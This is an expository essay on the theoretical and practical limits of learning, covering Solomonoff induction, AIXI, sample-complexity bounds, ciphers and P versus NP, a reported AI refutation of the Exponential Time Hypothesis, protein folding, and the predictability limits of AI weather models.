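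The reason is easiest to see when the source involves no chance. The true program is 1,000 bits long, so it starts with a weight of 2^(−1000), and the learner never discards it. All the programs together start with a weight of at most 1. Each time the learner bets on the wrong digit, it discards the programs that were also wrong, which held at least half of the remaining weight. A thousand mistakes would reduce the total to the weight of the true program alone, so the learner can't make more than 1,000.

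Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007) write in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* that a better bound can't be expected for binary data, because each digit reveals at most one bit about its source. The bound doesn't show when the mistakes will happen. A source that prints a billion 0s and then switches to 1s has a short program, so the learner makes few mistakes, but one of them comes after a billion digits. A learner that has made no mistakes for a long time may therefore still have something to learn.

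Chernov and colleagues also showed that future errors depend on how much of the source's description is missing from the past data. In their example, a source repeats one colour picture, 512 pixels on each side, forever. If the picture is random, its complexity is about 6.3 million bits, and Solomonoff's bound allows millions of errors. Once the learner has seen the picture, it knows almost everything about the source, and the newer bound allows only a small, constant number of further errors.

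In a fixed computable world, even the best possible learner has a finite amount to learn. The weather, prices and inhabitants of such a world can keep changing, as long as one finite program, possibly using random inputs, generates all the changes. Learning is endless only if new structure keeps appearing that no finite program contains.

The bent coin illustrates both cases. If it lands heads with a probability of exactly 0.7, a short program can describe it, and the ideal learner's total extra loss is finite. If the probability is instead a number with endless digits that no program can calculate, there is always another digit to learn. At the earlier estimate of 0.7/*t* extra bits for toss *t*, the total reaches about 10 bits after a million tosses and grows by roughly another 1.7 bits each time the number of tosses rises tenfold. Learning never ends in this case, but it keeps slowing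 down, because the total grows only in proportion to log *t*.

A finite amount of information can still take a very long time to learn. If describing the world took 10²⁵ bits, a learner that absorbed a billion new bits a second would need about 300 million years. The theorem also assumes that a program could, in principle, simulate the real world. Genewein and colleagues say most researchers accept this, although the physicist Roger Penrose has suggested that consciousness may involve physics that no program can reproduce.

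### AIXI and the most intelligent agent

In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's learner, which only observes, to an agent called AIXI, which also acts and receives rewards. Its hypotheses are programs that take in the agent's actions and output observations and rewards. AIXI discards the programs that don't match what has happened so far. It then considers every possible plan, each of which specifies a response to everything that might happen, and calculates the reward that each remaining program predicts for it. It averages these rewards using the programs' weights, takes the first action of the plan with the highest average, and repeats the process.

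With ten possible actions and ten possible observations at each step, looking 20 steps ahead means examining 10⁴⁰ sequences for every program, so the theory has to assume unlimited computing time. AIXI needs no separate rule for exploring. It will open an unknown box only when it expects what it might learn to bring more reward later than it would lose by spending the time.

Hutter and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, used the same weights to define intelligence. An agent's Legg-Hutter score is

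Σ 2^(−*K*(environment)) × (the agent's expected reward in that environment)

summed over all computable environments, with total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Simple environments count most. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, though a specialist can beat it in a particular environment.

Intelligence in this sense has a maximum. The score can't exceed 1, and AIXI would still be the best agent if the scale were changed. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that agents a computer could run can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. One way is to store a table of everything AIXI would do in its first thousand or million steps, since rewards in the distant future count for little. But no program can work out in general what to put in the table.

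### The choice of starting point

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, which theorists call the reference machine. An interpreter can translate one language into another, so changing the language adds at most the interpreter's length to *K*. This limits the effect on prediction, but the effect could still be large. With an interpreter of 10,000 bits, the bound of 347 in the earlier example would rise to about 3,800.

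For an agent that acts, the choice of reference machine can be disastrous. Leike and Hutter constructed one that gives great weight to a particular threat: the world behaves normally as long as the agent follows a certain rule, but if the agent ever breaks the rule, it never gets any reward again. AIXI will then obey the rule whenever it expects doing so to earn slightly more than nothing. Because it never disobeys, it never discovers that the threat is false. If the rule is to predict digits by a method that gets only one in three right, AIXI will go on doing worse than a coin toss.

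Under some choices of universal Turing machine, doing nothing is almost the most intelligent policy. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a machine that stops AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on time and program length, from acting at all. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is optimal only relative to the chosen machine.

An obvious response to these contrived machines is to allow only natural ones. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), Rathmanner and Hutter consider calling a machine natural if it has a short interpreter on a standard machine, but they admit that there is no agreed standard. A short interpreter also guarantees little, because a machine rigged to make AIXI obey the rule whenever it expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward needs only ten extra bits to run an ordinary program.

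Perfect reasoning doesn't ensure that an agent keeps learning. AIXI's predictions become accurate for the actions it takes, but it may never learn what other actions would do. Designers could force it to explore, but Leike and Hutter warn that to guarantee it eventually finds good actions in every environment, it would have to try actions that, by its own predictions, are probably very harmful or dangerous.

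### Learning needs assumptions and examples

Solomonoff's weights reflect an assumption that the world is probably simple. Every learner has to assume something, and David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s explain why. If a learner has studied some yes-or-no cases and must predict three more, there are eight possible sets of answers. If all eight are equally likely, any learner, including AIXI, will get 1.5 right on average, the same as flipping a coin.

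Treating every set of answers as equally likely means assuming that the world has no patterns. Fewer than one in a thousand long strings of digits can be shortened by more than ten bits, so a string picked at random almost never has structure worth learning. Wolpert's theorems rule out a learner that does well in every conceivable world, but they don't limit learning in a world that has patterns.

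Even with the right assumptions, a learner needs enough examples. In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant founded a theory of how many. In its simplest form, one of *H* possible rules is correct, and the learner picks any rule that fits all its examples. To have a probability of at least 1 − *δ* of finding a rule that is wrong on no more than a fraction *ε* of new cases, it is enough to see

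(ln *H* + ln(1/*δ*)) / *ε*

examples. If each rule takes 1,000 bits to write down, *H* is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and about 70,000 examples are enough for an error rate of 1% with 99% confidence. The main term grows in proportion to the length of the description, just as Solomonoff's bound does. Halving the allowed error doubles the number of examples, so the returns diminish.

This formula gives a number of examples that is always sufficient, though a clever learner may need fewer. There are also minimums that apply to any learner, however clever. One example is a set of a thousand equally common yes-or-no questions, where knowing some of the answers doesn't help to predict the others. A learner can only guess at a question it hasn't seen. If the questions arrive at random, many will be repeats, and the learner needs about 3,900 examples before its expected error falls to 1%. If it can choose what to ask,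 it needs 980, because guessing at the remaining 20 gives an expected error of 1%. A superintelligence that designed its own experiments could need far less data in this way, but it would still need the 980 answers.

### No computer can run it

No computer, however fast, could run Solomonoff's learner exactly. A program may print the first ten digits correctly and then keep running without printing anything. Turing's result on halting means that no general method can tell whether it will ever print an eleventh. A real computer could run more and more programs for longer and longer. Its estimate of their combined weight would rise towards the true value, but it would have no general way to work out how far below that value the estimate still was.

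Every predictor that a computer can run also fails on some sequence, and Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, gives a short proof. For any such predictor, a second program can run it at every step and print the opposite of its prediction. The predictor then gets every digit of the resulting sequence wrong. The second program is hardly longer than the predictor, since it only adds an instruction to reverse the answer. A simple predictor therefore fails on some simple sequence, and a predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to *n* bits must have a complexity of about *n* bits itself.

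A program can't escape this limit by using more computing time, or by rewriting itself without taking in anything new. Anyone could reproduce the latest version from the original program and the number of rewrites, so 10³⁰ rewrites would add little more than 100 bits to the program's complexity. To become much stronger in Legg's sense, the program needs information from outside.

Legg also proved that, past a certain complexity, nobody can prove that a predictor is this strong. Suppose a short program searches through all the proofs that follow from some set of axioms, and prints the first predictor proven to learn every sequence with a complexity of up to a million bits. The program would then be a short description of that predictor, whose shortest description must be about a million bits long. This is impossible, so no such proof exists. Legg estimates that for reasonable axioms this limit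 applies from around 1,000 bits, the length of 125 letters of text. He expects very general predictors to be developed mainly by experiment, as language models already are.

These theorems rule out less than they seem to, because the sequences that only complex predictors can learn take an extremely long time to compute. Legg shows that a single short predictor will eventually learn any sequence whose *n*th digit takes fewer than 2^*n* steps to compute for all large *n*. For the hundredth digit, that allows about 10³⁰ steps. But this predictor is useless in practice because it runs a vast number of programs for a vast number of steps. Real learners run out of computing time long before they reach Legg's limit, and some sources, such as good ciphers, follow simple rules that would take more calculation to discover than any machine can do.

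### What Gödel and Turing leave open

Gödel's and Turing's theorems apply to any learner that is a computer program, however powerful the computer. *Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) makes this point and adds that an agent can't, in general, work out how far ahead its predictions will stay accurate. The paper is short and only sketches its proofs, so the claim about predictions is less certain than the theorems it builds on.

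Neither theorem sets a level of skill at which learning has to stop. A learner can't settle every case of Turing's halting problem, but it can settle more and more of them by running a program until it stops or by finding a proof that it never will. Similarly, if a set of axioms leaves a statement undecided, mathematicians can add a new axiom that decides it. They may have no proof that the new axiom is true, and the larger set will leave other statements undecided.

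If anything, Gödel's work supports the idea of endless learning. No learner that is a program can exhaust mathematics, because there will always be true statements it hasn't proved. But those statements may become harder to reach and less useful, and nothing in Gödel's work suggests that a learner would find them at a steady rate.

### Ideal learners that share a world

AIXI considers only computable worlds but isn't computable itself, so it can't represent itself as part of the world or consider that the world might contain another AIXI. When several learners share a world, each has to predict others that are trying to predict it.

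*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes an ideal agent that predicts its own actions as well as its observations. Each of its hypotheses describes a whole universe that includes the agent. To allow for universes with other agents of the same kind, the design uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device. The true universe is then among the agent's hypotheses, and the agent's predictions converge on the truth even though the other agents are learning too.

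This changes how such an agent behaves. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. AIXI would treat its choice as separate from the other player's. The agent designed by Meulemans and colleagues can recognise that an identical copy will probably choose as it does, and so cooperate.

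Rivals that keep learning therefore don't by themselves make learning endless, because an ideal learner could learn how its rivals learn. An ordinary learner, much smaller than its world, might still have to track its rivals forever. The new theory repairs a gap in AIXI, but nobody can build either the oracle or AIXI.

### Whether pretraining approximates the ideal

Genewein and colleagues argue that companies may already be building a rough version of the ideal learner. Suppose a network trains on sequences of coin tosses. Half come from fair coins and half from coins that land heads 90% of the time, and the network isn't told which. After three heads in a row, the best prediction is an 84% chance of another head. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, gives that number by weighting each kind of coin by how likely it is after three heads. A network that minimises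 its loss must arrive at the same number, although nobody programmed the rule into it.

Pretraining does this with the enormous variety of sources behind internet text. On this view, a language model learns to weigh many hypotheses, much as Solomonoff's learner weighs programs, and comes closer to the ideal as it grows. Developers could then add planning, as AIXI does. Genewein and colleagues call these arguments neither complete nor conclusive. They say that current systems are weak at continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning, and that brute-force approximations of AIXI need rapidly growing compute for steady gains.

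*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that language models compress the statistics of their text, losing detail in the process, rather than find the programs that produced it. On this account, runaway self-improvement would require systems that build explicit symbolic models. The difference should show up in unfamiliar cases. A system that has found the rule for multiplication can multiply numbers of any length, but one that has learned only what multiplication problems usually look like will fail as the numbers get longer.

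Solomonoff's bound also allows a comparison between language models and an ideal learner, whose total extra loss from having too little text can never exceed the complexity of whatever produces the text. For language models, according to the corrected version of DeepMind's loss formula, this extra loss falls as the amount of text to the power −0.37. Added up over one pass through Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, it comes to about 240 billion bits, or 30 gigabytes. This figure is rough because the formula describes finished training runs. If the trend continued, the total would grow without limit as the model read more.

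Either human writing contains practically endless structure, like Hutter's infinite list of ever rarer facts, or present methods are far from ideal. Both may be true, since the better training methods that Kim and colleagues tested needed less text but hardly changed the rate at which more text improved results.

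## Ciphers, which no known method can learn from examples

An ideal learner with unlimited computing time could break a modern cipher after seeing three examples, but a real learner could see a trillion and still do no better than guessing. The most widely used cipher, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), is a published procedure that fits in a few kilobytes of code. It uses a secret key, which can be 256 bits long, to scramble a block of 128 bits into another 128 bits. Suppose a learner knows the procedure, sees blocks before and after they are scrambled with the same key, and must predict how that key will scramble a new block.

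Each example rules out all but about one in 2¹²⁸ of the wrong keys. After two examples, roughly one of the 2²⁵⁶ wrong keys remains, and a third example almost certainly eliminates it. Three scrambled blocks, 48 bytes in all, therefore contain enough information to identify the key, but extracting it is hard. Neural networks learn by small improvements, which AES doesn't allow. Changing one bit of the key changes about half the bits of the output, so a guess with 255 of the 256 key bits right predicts no better than a completely wrong one.

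### Functions that look random

In 1986 Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined what a good cipher has to achieve, which they called a pseudorandom function. Anybody with the key can compute the function quickly, but nobody without the key can tell it from a table of random numbers in a reasonable time, even by carefully choosing which inputs to test.

They also showed how to build one from a generator that stretches a 256-bit key into 512 bits that look random. For the input 0110, the function stretches the key and keeps the left half of the result because the first bit is 0. It then stretches that half and keeps the right half of the new result because the second bit is 1. It repeats this for each remaining bit, and the last half it keeps is the output. A 256-bit input takes only 256 steps, although there are 2²⁵⁶ possible paths.

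No efficient program can learn such a function. Suppose one could study examples and then predict one bit of each new output correctly 51% of the time. Someone could run it on a box that contains either the function or a random table. It would be right only half the time on the table, so about 40,000 predictions would be enough to tell which was in the box. This contradicts the definition of the function, which is that no efficient program can tell it from a random table.

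A cipher is a fairly complicated function, so this leaves open whether simpler rules are easier to learn. In 1989 Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed that some are not. They used public-key encryption, in which anyone can encode a message but only the holder of a secret key can decode it. Anyone can therefore make unlimited examples by picking a bit, encoding it, and recording the coded message with the bit as its answer. A program that learned to give the right bit for new coded messages would break the encryption.

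Kearns and Valiant then proved that a short logical formula, or a shallow network of simple units, can decode the message if each example includes some intermediate results, which anybody can calculate from the coded message. If the code is secure, no efficient method can learn every formula or network of that kind, however the method represents what it learns. This doesn't show that such networks are common, or that anything in nature behaves like one.

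### Trying every key

Without a better method, an attacker has to try keys one by one, and will find the right one after 2²⁵⁵ trials on average, or about 5.8 × 10⁷⁶. If each trial erases just one bit, physics sets a minimum energy cost, the Landauer limit, of about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. The whole search then takes

5.8 × 10⁷⁶ × 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 1.7 × 10⁵⁶ joules.

The Sun gives out about 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules a year, so the search would use its entire output for 10²² years, around a trillion times the age of the universe. Real chips erase far more than one bit per trial. A computer that erased nothing could in principle avoid using this energy, but it would still have to run all the trials.

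A quantum computer would need far fewer steps than an ordinary one. Lov Grover showed in 1996 that it can search *N* possibilities in about 0.8 × √*N* steps, which is 2.7 × 10³⁸ for a 256-bit key. At a billion steps a second, that would still take more than 10²¹ years. Adding machines also helps less than it does in an ordinary search, because a million quantum computers would be only a thousand times faster than one.

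Quantum computers would weaken some public-key codes much more. A quantum computer running an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994 could quickly factor the large numbers on which Kearns and Valiant's codes depend, so their proofs wouldn't apply to a quantum learner. Researchers have since based similar proofs on lattice problems, which concern regular grids of points in many dimensions. No known quantum algorithm solves these problems efficiently.

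### P against NP

Anyone with three examples can check a proposed key almost instantly, yet finding the key seems hopeless. The P versus NP question is whether problems whose solutions are easy to check can be hard to solve. P is the class of problems that a program can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of their size *n*, such as *n*³. NP is the class whose solutions a program can check that quickly. Fixed powers grow far more slowly than exponentials such as 2^*n*. When *n* is 100, *n*³ is a million and 2^*n* is about 10³⁰. Most researchers believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it.

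If P equalled NP and NP problems could be solved quickly in practice, ciphers like AES would fail. Learning would also become much easier, because a program could efficiently find the shortest fast-running rule that fitted its examples.

A proof that P and NP differ wouldn't prove that ciphers are safe, though, because it would concern only the worst case. Every fast method would fail on some instances of a hard problem, but those instances might be one in a billion, and a cipher with one secure key in a billion is useless. Cryptographers need a one-way function, which is easy to compute and hard to reverse for nearly every input. They can build pseudorandom functions from one-way functions, but nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. All the results about unlearnable rules depend on assumptions of this kind. These theories also describe how difficulty grows with size, but AES has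 a fixed size, so people trust it mainly because experts have attacked it for 25 years without breaking it.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 AI systems produced proofs against a related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of *n* variables to satisfy a list of conditions such as "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true". The hypothesis is that, for some constant *c* above zero, every method takes at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case. There are 2^*n* ways to choose, and the best earlier methods took about 2^(0.39*n*) steps.

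According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, an OpenAI model found a faster method on 16 October, and the company checked the proof the next day in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. Anthropic published its own proof within hours of OpenAI's announcement. Genewein and colleagues call the two results "candidate refutations". Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT agreed to examine OpenAI's proof, but warned that their involvement did not certify it. *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) reported on 7 November that the experts had not yet given their verdict.

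In the blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on Computational Complexity, the theorist Lance Fortnow writes that he hasn't verified the proof himself but that it is safe to assume the hypothesis is "toast". By then Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each written up a simpler version. A month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted their own 18-page proof, as Cook (2026) notes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Mazor and Pass used ChatGPT extensively but say the main ideas were theirs. With so many people reworking the argument, a fatal mistake is unlikely, and the hypothesis is almost certainly false.

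The new method has no practical use. Fortnow gives the main part of its running time as 2^(O(*n* log log *n*/√log *n*)), so the fraction log log *n*/√log *n* replaces *c*, and it shrinks to zero extremely slowly as *n* grows. In the table, logarithms are base two and the constant hidden in the O is 1.

| Variables | log log *n* / √log *n* |
|---|---|
| 2¹⁶, or 65,536 | 1 |
| 2⁶⁴, or about 10¹⁹ | 0.75 |
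| 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷ | 0.5 |
| 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸ | 0.31 |

On these figures, the new method would beat the old 0.39 only for formulas with more than about 10¹⁶⁸ variables. For comparison, the observable universe has around 10⁸⁰ atoms. A different hidden constant would change this threshold greatly.

A confirmed refutation would not break AES. Nobody derived the cipher's security from the hypothesis, and P versus NP would remain open because the new running time is still far above any fixed power of *n*. To use the method on AES, an attacker would have to rewrite the key search as a 3-SAT formula, with extra variables for the intermediate bits of the calculation. With 10,000 variables, the method would beat trying every key only if the fraction in the exponent were below 0.026, and for a formula of that size it is about 1. Fortnow describes a similar obstacle for other famous problems,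 such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* reports that Williams asked OpenAI early on whether any encryption was affected, and that the company had checked and was reasonably sure none was.

The refutation would, however, remove the support for hundreds of theorems that assume the hypothesis, including any security proof that relied on it. Fortnow points out that the theorems' conclusions may still be true. The refutation also gives some reason to be less confident that one-way functions exist. As far as anyone knows, their existence doesn't depend on the hypothesis, but it is another unproved claim that experts believe mainly because nobody has disproved it.

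A more direct threat to a cipher is a flaw in its design, and AI systems have begun to find these. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview helped to develop. One was on a weakened version of AES with a 128-bit key and seven rounds of scrambling instead of the usual ten. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Just Cracked a Post-Quantum Test Scheme* (2026) reports that this attack ran 200 to 800 times faster than the previous one but still needed an impractical amount of data. The other was on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. For a small test version, it cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

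Neither attack affects any system in use. But the model found the symmetry behind the HAWK attack by studying the published mathematics, without training on coded messages. A superintelligence might break a cipher this way even if no method could learn it from examples.

### Structure that a limited learner can find

The output of a cipher has low Kolmogorov complexity, since a short program and a key can reproduce it, but a learner that can't find the key can't use that program. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) propose a measure that takes the learner's computing time into account. For every program that can assign probabilities to the data within a fixed time, they add the program's length to the number of bits needed to record the data using its predictions. The program with the smallest total is the best available explanation. Its length is the data's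 epiplexity, which measures the structure a learner with that much time can extract. The remaining bits measure what still looks random to that learner.

A million zeros have almost no epiplexity, because a tiny program can produce them. A million bits from a secure cipher also have almost none, because a learner that can't break the cipher can do no better than treat them as coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues prove this for any secure pseudorandom generator. English text, by contrast, has a lot of both structure and randomness.

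Epiplexity can be estimated by training a neural network and measuring the area between its loss curve and its final loss. If the loss starts 2 bits per token above its final level and falls in a straight line over a million tokens, the area is a million bits. With a good cipher the loss never falls, so the area is zero. One experiment compared this shortcut with a stricter method, in which a student network learns from data that a teacher network generates. Across four groups of datasets, the shortcut usually gave larger values, but the two methods ranked the datasets fairly similarly by how much structure they had. The shortcut therefore seems better for comparing datasets than for measuring the exact amount of structure in one.

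AlphaZero could learn a great deal, as measured by epiplexity, from games that a short program generated, because storing patterns helps a player that can't calculate perfect play. Computation can therefore give a limited learner something new to learn, even without outside information. Finzi and colleagues prove that epiplexity has no fixed maximum if one-way functions exist, but they guarantee growth only in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data.

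### Why proteins are easier than ciphers

Much of science may be far easier to learn than AES, because nature, unlike a cipher, wasn't designed to defeat prediction. The best example is protein folding. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and its function depends largely on the shape it folds into. If each link in a chain of 100 could take three positions, there would be 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes, over a billion times the number of 128-bit keys. Theorists have proved that even in simplified models, finding the shape with the lowest energy is at least as hard, in the worst case, as any problem in NP.

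DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 nevertheless learned to predict the shapes of most natural proteins it was tested on. In a blind test that John Jumper and colleagues reported in 2021, its typical error for a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method had a typical error of 2.8 ångströms.

AlphaFold succeeded because proteins have regularities that ciphers lack. Proteins with similar chains usually fold into similar shapes, so a roughly correct rule gives roughly correct predictions. When two amino acids far apart on the chain touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, so comparing related proteins shows which ones touch. Natural selection has also favoured chains that fold reliably, so the hardest cases to predict are rare.

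The example shows that neither a vast number of possibilities nor a proof of worst-case hardness is a good guide to whether people or machines can learn a natural rule. It doesn't show that most natural rules are as easy to learn. AlphaFold relied on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over half a century, and it does less well on proteins with few known relatives. It also predicts a protein's finished shape, not the movements that lead to it. And the regularities scientists know about are mostly those that were possible to find. If some natural process did behave like a cipher, its output would look like noise, and scientists might never suspect that it followed a rule.

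## Weather forecasts and experiments that take real time

A weather forecaster knows the physics, much of it more than a century old, but not the exact state of the atmosphere when the forecast begins, much as a codebreaker knows how AES works but not the key. Thermometers, balloons and satellites measure the atmosphere imperfectly and leave gaps. The resulting errors grow as the forecast runs because the atmosphere is chaotic, meaning that small errors grow exponentially.

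### How errors use up a forecast

Suppose a forecast starts with temperatures that are wrong by 0.1°C, the error doubles every two days, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches 3.2°C. The error is 0.2°C after two days and 0.4°C after four, and it reaches 3.2°C after ten. In general,

forecast horizon = (1/λ) × ln(tolerated error / initial error)

where λ is the growth rate of the error. Doubling every two days makes λ about 0.35 a day, and the formula gives ten days again. Ganguly states the formula for any program that works with finite precision.

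| Initial error | Forecast horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.1°C | 10 days |
| 0.05°C | 12 days |
| 0.01°C | 17 days |
| 0.001°C | 23 days |
| 0.0000001°C | 50 days |

Halving the error extends the forecast by two days, however good or bad it was to begin with. Making the error a million times smaller adds only 40 days. If the errors are random and forecasters reduce them by averaging, each halving takes four times as many measurements, so ten extra days would take about a thousand times as many. The length of the forecast again follows the curve log *t*.

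A superintelligence could forecast further ahead by writing a better weather model and by working out the starting state more accurately from the same instruments. But λ is a property of the atmosphere, and thinking cannot recover a detail that left no trace in any measurement. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), a mathematical study of AI forecasting, concludes that this limits detailed forecasts by any model, whatever its design or training.

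### The two-week limit

By the formula alone, a small enough initial error would allow a forecast of any length. The real atmosphere seems harder to predict than that. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow much faster than errors in large ones, such as storm systems, and then spread to the large ones.

Suppose, for illustration, that an error takes six days to spread from storm systems to the whole globe, three days to reach storm systems from features half their size, a day and a half to reach those features from ones half their size, and so on. However small the initial error, it spoils the whole forecast in less than 12 days, because 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … never exceeds 12. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect.

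Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, measured it in ICON, a physics-based model developed in Germany. They ran ICON several times from almost identical starting states and timed how long the runs took to drift apart. Then they repeated this with smaller and smaller differences, down to a thousandth of the error in today's measurements. Until the differences were about a tenth of today's error, each reduction bought as much extra time as the formula predicts. After that it bought less and less, and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days. (The exact figure depends on how much drift a user will accept.)

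Other estimates are similar. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the two-week figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who used an early model in which errors doubled every five days. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues found that cutting current errors in the starting conditions tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. Some later simulations give 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 within them.

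All these figures come from simulations. To measure the limit directly, someone would need a second Earth, identical except for one small disturbance.

### AI weather models that lack the butterfly effect

Since 2022 neural networks have become some of the best weather forecasters. Huawei's Pangu-Weather and DeepMind's GraphCast learn to predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours or a day ahead from past weather, rather than by solving the equations of physics. They train on about 40 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physics-based model. Feeding each prediction back in produces a longer forecast.

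Few people expected forecasting from data alone to work. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that it would take about 10³⁰ years of weather records. That estimate assumed a forecaster who searches the records for a day almost identical to today and copies what came next. Neural networks instead learn a smooth rule, and can apply what they learn from a storm in one region to other regions. The estimate was right only for one way of learning, and other calculated limits on learning may have the same weakness.

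Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tested whether Pangu-Weather had also learned how errors grow. With initial errors as large as today's, it behaved much like ICON. When they made the initial errors a thousand times smaller, the errors grew explosively in ICON for the first few hours, but in Pangu-Weather they grew at the same slow rate as large ones. After three days, the spread between Pangu-Weather's runs, measured by the energy of the wind differences, was about 100,000 times smaller than in ICON. Anyone who relied on Pangu-Weather's error growth would conclude that better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely.

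None of the six AI models in their 2026 tests reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. GraphCast and NeuralGCM seemed to have a forecast limit of 15 to 17 days, but it came from rounding errors in the graphics chips, not from thunderstorms. On ordinary processors, this noise disappeared from NeuralGCM and shrank in GraphCast. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) found that models designed to produce a range of possible forecasts also struggle to reproduce the fast early growth of small errors.

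Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the cause is the training data, which leave out small, fast processes. They tested this on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on only the slow variables, at long intervals, forecast them well but had no butterfly effect. Networks trained on all the variables, at short intervals, had something close to the butterfly effect, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. Pangu-Weather has the same trade-off. Its version with one-day steps makes useful forecasts up to 9.3 days ahead, while the version with one-hour steps makes them only 2 days ahead.

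A network can apparently learn how thunderstorms affect the wider weather on average without simulating each storm, which avoids the errors that simulation introduces. This is useful for forecasting, but it makes these models poor evidence about how predictable the atmosphere is. Hassanzadeh and colleagues add that an AI model isn't necessarily wrong when it disagrees with a physics-based model, since physics-based models have flaws too.

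### Thirty-day forecasts made after the event

Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast to challenge the two-week limit. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a forecast from the recorded weather, compared it with what happened, and adjusted the starting state to reduce the error, then repeated the process many times. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in measuring the atmosphere, yet they reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average. In 61 cases where the starting state was fitted to 32 days of weather, the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days and were useful for 27.5.

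Nobody could have made these forecasts in advance, because choosing the starting state required knowing the following month's weather. The experiment shows that GraphCast can follow the real weather for about a month if it starts from another state close to the measured one. Vonich and Hakim think the atmosphere itself must be at least that predictable on large scales, and that small errors may affect large weather patterns less than most meteorologists believe.

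Another possibility is that the changes made up for GraphCast's own mistakes. If the new starting states were simply closer to the truth, they should also help other models. They did help Pangu-Weather, but its error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Differences in the data that the two models accept may explain part of the gap.

Vonich and Hakim fitted the 732 main forecasts to only 14 days of weather, and the forecasts stayed better than ordinary ones until about day 30. This is less surprising than it looks, because a forecast fitted to nearly match the weather on day 14 is much like a new forecast that starts that day. It should stay useful for another week or two even if the two-week limit is real.

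In November 2026 Vonich and Hakim cast doubt on their own result. Adjusting the starting state had reduced the total error over ten days by 79%. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, they left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast instead, separately for each of 36 dates, and the error fell by 76%. Doing both reduced it by 80%, and using a different adjustment for each day of the forecast reduced it by 87%. So a good fit doesn't show whether the original error came from the measurements or the model, and a sufficiently flexible fit may only be reproducing one particular stretch of weather.

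Vonich and Hakim then accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. With this rule, the new starting states improved GraphCast's forecast by 31% instead of 79%, and Pangu-Weather's by 21% instead of 14%. The improvement shared by both models is the most likely to reflect real errors in the measurements, though the models could also share mistakes because both learned from ERA5. Vonich and Hakim now write that the risk of overfitting "raises uncertainty" about whether their 30-day result shows a longer natural limit. The classical limit may still be too short, but nobody has yet exceeded it by that much with a forecast made in advance.

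### Superintelligence and pinball

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, applies chaos theory to a machine with any amount of intelligence and computing power. Such a machine would still have to measure the world, and quantum mechanics guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms. In a chaotic system, that uncertainty grows until it affects things people can see, so nothing can predict some facts about the future. Because plans rely on predictions, extra intelligence brings diminishing returns in these areas.

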